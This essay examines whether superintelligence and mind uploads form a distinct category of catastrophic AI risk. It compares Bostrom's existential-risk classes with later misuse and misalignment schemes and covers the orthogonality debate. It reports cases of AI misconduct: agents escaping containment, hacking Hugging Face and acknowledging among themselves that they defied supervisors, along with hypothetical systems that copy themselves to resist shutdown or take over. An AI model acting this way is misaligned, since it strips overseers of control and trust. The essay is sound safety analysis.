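# Whether superintelligence and uploaded minds form a distinct category of catastrophic AI risk

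## Where the categories come from: Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A nuclear war that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a world dictatorship that no one could ever overthrow. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the term its standard definition and listed nineteen specific risks, plus four catch-all entries for unforeseen dangers. Some of the nineteen involve a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals, and one involves a human mind that is copied into a computer and outgrows everybody else. Whether these are distinct kinds of catastrophe, or special cases of people misusing technology and of technological accidents, depends on what the terms mean and on how Bostrom sorted his list.

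### Superintelligence, uploads, misuse and misalignment

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. A system that surpassed the best people at physics, law, military planning and persuasion would qualify, but a chess program that beats every human player does not, because it can do nothing else. Definitions vary. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves the term for systems that beat large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks, while the US legislators Sanders and Casar, in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* (2026), would also apply it to a system that only matches people across a broad range of tasks. Bostrom's scenarios require the stricter definition because they rely on a system far ahead of everyone else. He thought it extremely unlikely that humanity would die out in a conventional war against robots of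 roughly human ability.

An upload is a particular person's mind run as software by emulating that person's brain. For example, engineers might scan a chemist's brain in fine detail and run a model of its neural activity on a computer. If the procedure worked, the program would have her childhood memories, her knowledge of chemistry and her goals. Researchers call this still hypothetical technology whole brain emulation. By Bostrom's definition, a successful upload must keep the original person's consciousness as well as their memories, skills and values. Newly designed AI, including the models in use today, does not copy any particular brain.

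Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system aims at and what its developers or users intended. In 2026, for example, OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their human supervisors had asked.

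Shah and colleagues distinguish ordinary mistakes from misuse and misalignment. Their example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. They separate the three categories by who has bad intent: the user in misuse, the AI system in misalignment, and nobody in a mistake. A fourth category, structural risks, covers harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault. They warn that the categories overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself.

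Distinguishing misuse from misalignment matters in practice because a remedy for one may worsen the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that misaligned AI of general human-level ability poses catastrophic risks, and that aligned AI of the same ability creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that reliably does what people want may also follow the wishes of people with terrible aims. The paper concludes that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the danger from misuse, although developers could in principle find techniques that do not.

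### How Bostrom defined existential risk

Bostrom, then in Yale's philosophy department, published his peer-reviewed paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002. Beard and Torres (2024) date the start of the unified field to this paper in their history of existential risk research, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*. Novelists and scientists had written about the end of humanity for two centuries, but they tended to consider one threat at a time and to focus on extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Bostrom considered the threats together and included anything that would permanently keep humanity from fulfilling its potential.

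Bostrom began by classifying risks on two scales, scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be personal (one person), local (a population) or global (all of humankind and its successors). Intensity is how badly the risk would affect each member of the group. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm kills them or irreversibly cripples them, leaving little chance of the sort of life they aspire to. Together the scales give six categories. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. Bostrom's local examples are a recession in one country, which is endurable, and a genocide, which is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. Probability is a third dimension, so a risk can be existential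 even if it is very unlikely.

Bostrom's formal definition covers any risk that, if realised, would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half includes disasters that everyone survives. Bostrom counted a life sentence in prison as terminal for one person, though the prisoner goes on living, and he thought all of humanity could end up in a comparable position. The loss of potential must be permanent. He classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it. He also excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, which would be terminal for the cities under attack but would not destroy the potential of the species.

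Bostrom's use of "risk" depends on what people know at the time. Some of the builders of the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists later established that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts the first test as an existential risk because the people involved could not rule out the disaster with what they knew. By the same standard, a technology that no one has built can be listed without proof that it is dangerous. Bostrom still excluded some hazards, including supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts, because he thought them too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster.

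Bostrom argued for studying such risks in advance because nobody can manage them by trial and error. People learned to handle car accidents, epidemics and even world wars by suffering them repeatedly and adjusting, but an existential catastrophe, he wrote, leaves "no opportunity to learn from errors". He added that existing institutions developed in response to other kinds of risk, that countries may do too little because they benefit from each other's precautions, and that the harm is much greater if future generations count.

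### The four classes

Bostrom sorted existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, names he took from a poem by T. S. Eliot and from the title of a book on general relativity. Three of the four definitions rely on posthumanity, his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than people have now.

A bang is a relatively sudden extinction, caused for instance by a doomsday virus engineered by a terrorist. In a crunch, human life continues but never reaches posthumanity. This could happen if civilisation collapsed after using up the easily extracted coal and oil that survivors would need to rebuild it. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives but achieves only a very small part of what was possible and desirable, as under a world government that permanently enforces one mistaken creed. In a whimper, a posthuman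 civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably drifts away from the things people value. Bostrom's main example is an evolutionary contest among minds that can copy themselves almost instantly, in which those that spend resources on play or other unproductive pursuits are outcompeted by those that don't.

All four definitions describe how things end up, so Beard and Torres call this a classification of risks by outcome. Intent doesn't affect a risk's class, because a bang can be either an accident or a deliberate act of destruction. A terrorist's virus and a laboratory accident therefore belong to the same class. Within each class, though, most of the entries are causes, such as nuclear war, resource depletion or an asteroid. Beard and Torres find this cause-by-cause method throughout the early field. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom later edited with the astrophysicist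 Milan Ćirković, is organised this way, with three main parts on nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts.

The 2002 list separates deliberate from accidental harm for some technologies but not others. Nanotechnology, here meaning the construction of machines molecule by molecule, has two entries among the bangs, with deliberate misuse first and accidental misuse sixth. Engineered organisms have one entry, which covers both a tyrant's weapon and an accident in which Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced a lethal one. Bostrom also cautioned that the line between accident and design can blur. States that use a technology for military purposes may accept an ongoing risk of accidents that careful engineers could have avoided, as the nuclear powers did when they put large arsenals on hair-trigger alert.

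### Where AI and uploads appear

Bostrom lists badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the eleven bangs, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that he separately argues humanity may be living in. Engineered organisms are fifth and asteroids or comets tenth. The other entries in which a superintelligence or an upload takes control are shrieks.

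| Entry in the 2002 list | Class and place | Whose goals prevail | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly programmed superintelligence | Bang, 4th | Nobody's: the makers gave the system its goals by mistake | Extinction |
| Takeover by a transcending upload | Shriek, 1st | One uploaded person's | A posthuman world of little worth |
| Flawed superintelligence | Shriek, 2nd | Nobody's: the makers gave the system its goals by mistake | A posthuman world of little worth |
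| Repressive global regime | Shriek, 3rd | The rulers', who may be the owners or designers of the first superintelligence | A posthuman world of little worth |

Bostrom ordered the risks within each class roughly by probability, an explanation he gave first for the bangs and later extended to all four lists. He ranked the bangs by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and offered that order more as a starting point for discussion than as a firm claim. He did not assign a numerical probability to any single entry or rank entries across classes, so his list can't be used to compare the upload takeover, first of the shrieks, with nuclear war, second of the bangs. He commented only loosely on whole classes, saying that crunches seemed much less probable than bangs and that shrieks appeared to have substantial probability.

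One cause, a superintelligence with faulty goals, appears twice in the table, once among the bangs and once among the shrieks. Bostrom opens the shrieks entry, on flawed superintelligence, with the word "Again" and describes the same error as in the bangs entry. There, someone asks a system to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the matter of the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. A system with different faulty goals might leave posthuman beings alive in a world that had lost nearly everything worthwhile. The route to disaster is the same until the system takes over, and its goals determine which class the result falls into. The split also makes the danger look smaller than Bostrom may have thought it was, because fourth place among the bangs reflects only the chance that such a system kills everyone. The chance that it takes over with some other result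 is counted among the shrieks.

The shrieks, by contrast, group together three different causes: an ambitious upload, a machine with faulty goals, and a small group in control of an obedient machine. All three lead to a future that reflects the preferences of a single party. Classifying risks by outcome therefore merges some failure modes, the causal routes by which things go wrong, and divides others. Whether superintelligence and uploads are categories of their own depends on the failure mode, so the four classes cannot settle it.

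Some AI scenarios do not fit neatly into any class. In a note to the crunches, Bostrom considers a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. (He writes "whimper" in the note, but its position and reasoning fit a crunch.) He says such a machine would have to be too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself, since otherwise the case would be a shriek. The fourth bang is also hard to classify, because bangs require that Earth-originating intelligent life go extinct, and a superintelligence that has killed every human being is arguably such life. Bostrom plainly meant the death of humankind, the word he uses in the entry itself, but his wording leaves open whether the machine counts as a survivor. Uploads and machine intelligences also appear in the main whimper, as fast-copying minds whose competition eliminates what people value. In that scenario, no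 individual system needs to have faulty goals or take over.

Unlike the other entries in the table, the upload entry explicitly assumes that uploads come before human-level artificial intelligence. In this scenario, one upload enhances itself, in a runaway process, to superhuman intelligence while everybody else stays at a roughly human level. If machines of human ability or better already existed, the upload would have rivals, and the scenario as Bostrom wrote it would not start. Its probability is therefore the probability that uploads come first, multiplied by the probability of a takeover given that they do. Bostrom placed the entry first among the shrieks but estimated neither probability.

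Bostrom saw superintelligence and uploading as potentially useful as well as dangerous. In his section on policy, he argued for reaching superintelligence early, because it could advise governments and would shorten the period in which destructive nanotechnology existed without a defence. He added that it might be important to reach superintelligence by uploading rather than through artificial intelligence.

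### The 2013 classification

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) replaced all four classes. He slightly changed the definition of existential risk, so that extinction had to be premature and the potential at stake was for *desirable* development. He also added finer steps to the grid, including a level of scope for risks that affect nearly all future generations. The larger change was to replace posthumanity as the standard with technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature approach the highest feasible level.

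The first of the new classes, human extinction, covers extinction before humanity reaches maturity. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, levels off, or repeatedly collapses and recovers. Flawed realisation means that humanity reaches maturity in a way that yields only a small part of the value it could have had and cannot be corrected later. Subsequent ruination means that humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later developments destroy them.

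Extinction corresponds closely to bangs, except that it no longer has to be sudden, and stagnation corresponds closely to crunches. The shrieks fit under flawed realisation. Bostrom split the whimpers, moving wasteful competition among machine intelligences to flawed realisation and making conquest by extraterrestrials an example of subsequent ruination.

The ranked lists of scenarios are gone, along with their separate AI entries. Machine intelligence now appears with biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology as one of three future technologies that seem to carry significant existential risk. Bostrom also names machine superintelligence among the important areas that researchers might neglect in favour of smaller risks that are easier to study. His one worked example involving AI is new. Machines replace biological intelligence, but their makers have built them in a way that leaves them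 without consciousness, so the future is rich and capable but no one is there to enjoy it. The harm comes from the successors' lack of consciousness, whatever goals they pursue, so it requires neither a takeover nor a malicious user.

The new definitions also affect the old fourth bang. Bostrom now explicitly defined "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, and he wrote that a sufficiently powerful civilisation of superintelligent machines would count as technologically mature. On a literal reading, a superintelligence that killed every human being and went on to master nature would be a case of flawed realisation, provided that it counts as intelligent life. This would put the two entries that the 2002 scheme separated back in one class. Bostrom does not draw this conclusion, but he came near it the same year in *Existential Risks FAQ* (Bostrom, 2013). He wrote there that if people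 replaced themselves with intelligent machines, it would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though it might be one if the machines' quality of life were far inferior to that of humans.

Takeover by an upload is missing from both 2013 texts. The FAQ lists machine superintelligence among the biggest risks, and also mentions the unwise use of human enhancement and technologies that could make global totalitarianism permanent, but it doesn't mention an upload seizing power. In the paper, emulated brains are something a mature civilisation could build and part of what is at stake. Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10<sup>54</sup> years of subjective life for minds running on computers. He gives no reason for dropping the takeover scenario, and since he doesn't rank scenarios in the paper, the scenario's absence is weak evidence that he had come to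 think it improbable.

The scenario still fits the scheme, since a world permanently shaped by one upload's preferences would be a flawed realisation if those preferences were bad enough. Whether they were is a value judgement, and Bostrom acknowledged that the criteria for extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive while those for the other two classes are normative. Beard and Torres object that most people do not hold the values behind this early work. They mean transhumanism, the view that humanity should use technology to transcend its biology, and a form of utilitarianism on which a larger population of happy beings is always better. Someone who rejects both could still dread permanent rule by an upload or a machine, but would describe it as a loss of freedom or self-government, without referring to a posthuman future.

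## What would make a category of risk distinct

Bostrom's 2002 classes group disasters by how they end, so two disasters in the same class may have little else in common. Someone who wants to know whether a kind of risk deserves its own category can compare it with the risks it most resembles, using four tests:

- Intent: does the harm depend on a person intending it?
- Mechanism: does it come about through a different chain of causes?
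- Safeguards: do different measures prevent it?
- Severity: does it have a different worst case, or a different chance of recovery?

### Two ways to start a nuclear war

A nuclear war could start because a government decides to attack, or because a warning system reports an attack that isn't happening and the country that believes itself under attack retaliates. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how close the world came to a war by false alarm on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the early warning system indicated that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. Soviet protocol was to respond to such a warning with a nuclear counterstrike. Petrov judged that the alarm was false and did not pass it on. A rare technical malfunction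 had set it off.

A deliberate war and a war by false alarm could be equally severe, killing the same number of people and leaving the survivors with the same prospects, but they differ in intent and mechanism. If Soviet commanders had retaliated after the false alarm in 1983, they would have launched their missiles on purpose, but they would have believed they were answering an attack, and nobody would have set out to start a war. A deliberate war begins with a political decision, while a war by false alarm begins with a faulty signal and a rule about how to respond to it.

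Deliberate attacks and wars by false alarm differ most clearly in their safeguards. Deterrence gives a government a reason not to attack, but it does not stop a sensor from malfunctioning. Hendrycks and his co-authors quote Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who wrote that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". Preventing a war by false alarm takes more reliable sensors, independent checks and more time to decide. Deterrence may make false alarms more dangerous, because it encourages each side to keep forces ready to retaliate at short notice.

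### How to weigh the tests

When the tests disagree, as they do here, mechanism and safeguards deserve the most weight. Severity alone is a poor guide because the same accident can end well or badly by luck. Intent alone can also mislead, because a dangerous AI system loose on the internet may behave the same way and be equally hard to stop whether somebody released it on purpose or by mistake.

The mechanism test needs a limit, however, because every disaster has its own mechanism if it is described in enough detail. A false alarm from a satellite differs slightly from one from a radar station, but few people would put them in separate categories. A difference in mechanism justifies a new category when it calls for different safeguards.

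Two risks can share many safeguards and still be distinct if solving one would leave the other unsolved. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point about AI with human-level general abilities. Even if developers aligned such a system, a person or group who controlled it might use it to dominate the world. A society that prevented this for some years could still suffer it later, after the technology, the institutions or the people in charge had changed. The case for separate categories is stronger if a remedy for one risk makes the other worse, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many alignment techniques may do.

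Severity includes the chance of recovery as well as the number of deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic rather than existential if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but humanity can eventually recover. One of its historical examples is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three existential outcomes: everyone dies; people survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation; or people survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going.

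Sienicki and Sienicki say that a claim about any of these outcomes needs its own argument. People live in many different places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster might leave survivors who could adapt and rebuild. Evidence that an AI system could cause enormous damage is therefore not evidence that the damage would be permanent. Two AI failures with similar causes may also differ greatly in severity if people can correct only one of them.

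### How published schemes divide AI risk

Researchers have proposed many ways to divide up AI risk, which differ mainly in the principle they use. By 2019 it was common to divide the risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added a third perspective, which they called structural. They explain the difference by asking what would happen if one person or organisation behaved differently. Changing a malicious user's motives or taking away their access could reduce the risk of misuse, and making an engineer more careful or competent could reduce the risk of an accident. When a risk is structural, changing any one party's behaviour would leave it about the same.

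Their main example concerns nuclear deterrence. AI might help a state track another state's missiles and submarines well enough to destroy them in a surprise attack. The threatened state might then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost the ability to retaliate. The resulting war might not directly involve any AI system and could happen without any malfunction or misuse, but AI would still have made it more likely.

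Hendrycks and colleagues sort risks by their proximate cause. In malicious use, the cause is someone's intention, and in an AI race it is competitive pressure on companies and states. Organisational risks are accidents that arise from complex systems and poor safety culture. In the last category, rogue AIs, the cause lies inside the system, which pursues goals against human interests. They describe this category as the problem of controlling a technology more intelligent than people, so superintelligence belongs in it.

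*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* treats rogue AIs separately because its other hazards, which are malicious users, competition and careless organisations, are common to many dangerous technologies. An oil spill or a nuclear leak is hard to clean up, but it does not resist the people cleaning it up. An AI system with goals of its own might, for example by making backup copies of itself in case it is switched off. This difference in mechanism affects both the safeguards and the chance of recovery.

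Hendrycks and colleagues do not put every rogue AI in their "rogue AIs" category. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project turned it into an autonomous agent called ChaosGPT, with instructions to "destroy humanity". It gathered research on nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter, but could not carry out long-term plans. The paper discusses ChaosGPT under malicious use because someone deliberately gave it those goals. A far more capable successor could be just as hard to control as a system that had acquired the same goals by mistake.

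Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind explicitly use the safeguards test to divide risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, so that each area contains pathways to harm that similar measures can address. They ask who has bad intent mainly because different measures work against a hostile person than against a hostile AI system. They leave mistakes out of their plan because they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely. They also leave out structural risks, which often require new norms or institutions that no single developer can provide. A superintelligence that knowingly acted against its developer's intentions would meet their definition of misalignment, but they defer any new risks specific to superintelligence to future work.

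The more recent *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, has three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as widespread job losses. Malfunctions include loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A takeover by a superintelligence would belong here, although the report defines loss of control by what the system does and sets no minimum level of intelligence.

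Classifying loss of control as a malfunction is a little awkward. The report's glossary defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. Yet the report acknowledges that a person could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they believe AI systems should be free of it. Such a system would be working as intended. The report describes misalignment as the more common concern, which may explain the classification.

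Other schemes classify risks differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) summarises two of them. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a catastrophe. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger classify risks by how advanced the AI is and by who is acting. Grey and Segerie describe how the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of more than 1,600 documented risks, classifies them by who causes the harm, when it emerges, and whether anyone intended it.

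| Scheme | Categories | Principle of division | Place of a superintelligence with faulty goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, accident, structure | Whether changing one party's behaviour would reduce the risk | Not mentioned |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, AI race, organisational risks, rogue AIs | Proximate cause | Rogue AIs |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Which safeguards work | Misalignment, with risks specific to superintelligence left for later |
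| Kasirzadeh | Decisive, accumulative | How the catastrophe unfolds | Decisive, if the takeover is sudden |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Narrow, young or mature AI, combined with human agency, AI agency, both, many agents or none | Level of AI and who acts | Mature AI acting on its own |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Human or AI; during development or after deployment; intended or unintended | Who, when and with what intent | Caused by AI; the other answers depend on the case |
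| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Source of the harm | Malfunctions, under loss of control |

The MIT scheme's question about intent is hard to answer for a superintelligence. Its makers would not have intended the harm, but the system itself might have planned every step. Shah and colleagues avoid this difficulty by distinguishing the user's intent from the AI system's. The intent test stated above concerns only people, so a catastrophe that a superintelligence plans and no person wants still differs from misuse.

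None of the seven schemes has a category for uploads. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not mention them, and the glossary of the 2026 safety report, which defines artificial general intelligence, has no entry for uploads, brain emulation or superintelligence. These omissions are weak evidence about how dangerous uploads would be, because several of the schemes have a narrower purpose than Bostrom's list. Bengio and colleagues assess general-purpose AI for policymakers, and Shah and colleagues consider only models trained by today's methods.

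Still, the omission shows that most of the schemes rely on a distinction between an AI system and the person using it. If an upload decided to seize power, there might be no separate user, since the person with the intention would also be the program carrying it out. The published categories therefore can't be readily used to classify uploads, and the four tests have to be applied to uploads directly.

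### The objection that real disasters mix causes

A sceptic might reply that all such categories are conveniences, and that real disasters have several kinds of cause at once. Many of the researchers who devised them would partly agree. Grey and Segerie divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, but they expect most real cases to combine these and say they use the division for explanation. They add that many risks in the MIT collection do not fit cleanly into any single category. Shah and colleagues also warn of overlaps and say that their four areas are "not a categorization".

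Past accidents give the sceptic some support. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers had turned the brake off for fear that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit. Commercial and career incentives therefore helped cause this accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that the labels "misuse" and "accident" tend to draw attention to the last step in a longer chain of causes.

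Even deliberate and accidental nuclear war can overlap. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, US warships dropped low-explosive depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, and its crew did not know whether a world war had already begun. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the captain and the political officer both consented to launch a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. A launch would have been deliberate but possibly based on a misunderstanding, so both deterrence and better communication were relevant to preventing it.

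Negligence is also hard to classify. If a company releases a system it knows might cause a catastrophe, and the catastrophe happens, the company did not intend the harm, but "accident" may seem too mild a word. In a discussion of the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter suggested that such cases fall between accident and misuse, and might even account for most of the existential risk. Rohin Shah, first author of the Google DeepMind paper, replied that people do assign blame for accidents involving products. They call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for instance, and still blame Boeing. Negligence belongs with accidents under the intent test, since nobody wants the harm. But the safeguards are different, because a company that already knows about a danger may need penalties or legal liability more than better engineering.

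The most detailed version of the objection traces whole pathways to disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how competition leads a company to spend less on information security, one of its AI systems leaks, and someone with malicious aims gets hold of it. Three of their four categories contribute to the same disaster. In Chin's example, an AI race leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system.

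Chin also compares six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions, including whether somebody intends the harm, whether humans or AI systems cause it, whether one agent or many are involved, and whether the causes act linearly or through feedback. On this comparison, a sudden loss of control to a superintelligence matches an attack with AI-designed biological weapons on five dimensions and differs only on intent and on who acts. In Chin's illustrative scenario, the superintelligence creates bioweapons. By contrast, sudden and gradual loss of control differ on at least four dimensions, although they share a name.

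Chin says that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and counting shared values treats every dimension as equally important, so the count doesn't show that a takeover by a superintelligence is just a biological attack with a different attacker. The safeguards in Chin's two pathways are also quite different. Against a human attacker, governments can restrict AI tools for designing pathogens, or limit the damage afterwards by preparing for pandemics. Almost all the measures proposed against a superintelligence would be taken before it exists, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Vaccines and protective equipment would constrain a terrorist group with one weapon much more than a system that could invent another method of attack.

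Separate categories are useful even when causes are mixed, because describing a mixture requires them. Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) accept that autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment interact, but deny that this justifies merging them into a single formula for risk, since the four may have different causes and need different safeguards. They propose tracing each pathway from the first failure to large-scale harm, then asking why attempts to intervene and recover would fail. Blocking one essential step reduces the risk from that pathway, but other pathways may remain open. In the leak described by Hendrycks and colleagues, competition started the chain of events, but better information security might have stopped it.

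### Why regulators and companies keep misuse and loss of control apart

Separating the categories also helps regulators and companies decide who must do what. For example, the European Union has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI that helps developers comply with its AI Act. According to Chin, the code lists four types of systemic risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A developer that follows the code must consider whether people could lose control of its model, even if it has shown that the model would not help anyone build a biological weapon.

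Company safety frameworks, which set out how developers plan to manage risks from more capable models, similarly separate the two problems. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Google DeepMind plans to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. The company trains models to refuse harmful requests, limits some capabilities to vetted users, and protects models from theft. Its own testers check these measures by trying to misuse the model.

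Shah and colleagues describe a plan against misalignment that begins with better oversight during training, so that the model does not acquire the wrong goals. If this fails, the developer treats the model as an untrusted insider, as a security team might treat an employee who could be working for a rival. The plan against misuse also includes monitoring and access controls, but directs them at the user rather than the model. Vetting customers would not stop a model from working against its developer.

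Legal and company categories don't always coincide. "Loss of control" in the EU's list names an outcome, so it could include both a system that escapes on its own and one that somebody instructs to escape. Shah and colleagues deliberately avoid defining their areas by such outcomes. Under their definitions, a system that escapes on its own is misaligned, while a user who orders an escape against the developer's wishes is misusing the system. The developer would want to contain the system in either case, but only the user's order gives the developer a reason to check who its customers are.

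## Flawed superintelligence: competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A flawed superintelligence has accurate knowledge and reasons and plans well, but it pursues goals its makers did not intend, so additional ability makes the outcome worse. By contrast, most faults make a machine worse at its job. A calculator with a damaged chip gets its sums wrong, and a navigation system with an old map sends drivers down closed roads. Users can see these errors, and repairing the fault makes the machine both safer and more capable.

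In Bostrom's example, a machine turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem. He describes the mistake as raising a subgoal to the status of a supergoal. People want to solve a mathematical problem for the sake of something else, such as designing a bridge or satisfying their curiosity, and they would give up if solving it required too great a sacrifice. For the machine, the answer is the supergoal, and nothing else counts against it. More computing hardware improves its chances of finding the answer, and the planets contain material for hardware. This reasoning is sound given the goal, and the machine is competent enough to act on it, whereas a less competent machine with the same goal would have run out of memory.

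The power-grid agent in Shah and colleagues' example would have acted differently if it had known about the maintenance. This suggests a way to tell ordinary errors from faulty goals in hard cases, which is to ask whether the system would still do the same thing if it knew all the relevant facts, including what its makers wanted. If it would, the fault lies in its goals.

The argument that a superintelligence could fail in this way, and that the failure would be dangerous, has four premises:

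1. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently.
2. Design or training can give a system goals that nobody intended.
3. Most goals make resources and continued operation useful.
4. Correcting a system gets harder as its capability grows.

If all four are true, a superintelligence with a faulty goal would have reasons to act against people's interests, and people might be unable to change its goal. How it would gain power and whether anyone would survive are further questions.

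### Intelligence and goals can vary independently

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this premise the orthogonality thesis, after the perpendicular axes of a graph. One axis is intelligence, by which Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The other is final goals, the things an agent pursues for their own sake. The thesis is that almost every point on the graph is a possible agent. A system could be very intelligent in this sense and use its intelligence only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

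The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of that name, the AI developer Ben Goertzel (2015) complains that writers often blur this distinction by arguing formally that terrible outcomes are possible but discussing them informally as though they were likely. The warning is fair, because orthogonality removes the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent but does not by itself give a reason to expect harm.

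A deeper objection is that the argument relies on two notions of intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021) think, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control. It would have to step outside its task and consider the wider situation, as people can. But orthogonality concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. They compare a foot soldier, who finds effective ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine with the general's kind of intelligence could reflect on its goals and drop the foolish ones.

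Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program. Those who worry about AI suppose the program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) replies that the program could consider the thought that something matters more than winning games, but would not accept it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes rejecting what is false. If an agent's only measure of value is the number of games it wins, the claim that something else matters more is false by that measure. To revise a goal after reflection, an agent needs a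 standard for comparing goals, and the standard it has at that moment is its current goal. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will judge a change of goal by whether it would produce more paperclips, and it almost never would.

On this view, instrumental intelligence is enough for both parts of the argument. Even the general is using instrumental intelligence, since she gives up the battle to win the war.

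Häggström concedes that his reply could fail if three controversial claims are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and an agent that knows them must act on them. A superintelligence might then give up making paperclips and pursue a better goal. He also admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. He is sceptical of the three claims but does not rule them out, so he treats them as lowering the risk rather than eliminating it.

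Bostrom anticipated part of this problem. He wrote that even if a fully rational agent would understand morality and act on it, a system might plan superbly without whatever faculty that requires. He cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at getting what he wants. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore succeeds only if general intelligence comes with moral motivation, and they do not establish that it does.

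### How a system could get a goal that nobody intended

A goal is wrongly specified when the makers ask for or reward the wrong thing and the system pursues exactly that. Bostrom's calculator is one example. Müller and Cannon mention that the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too.

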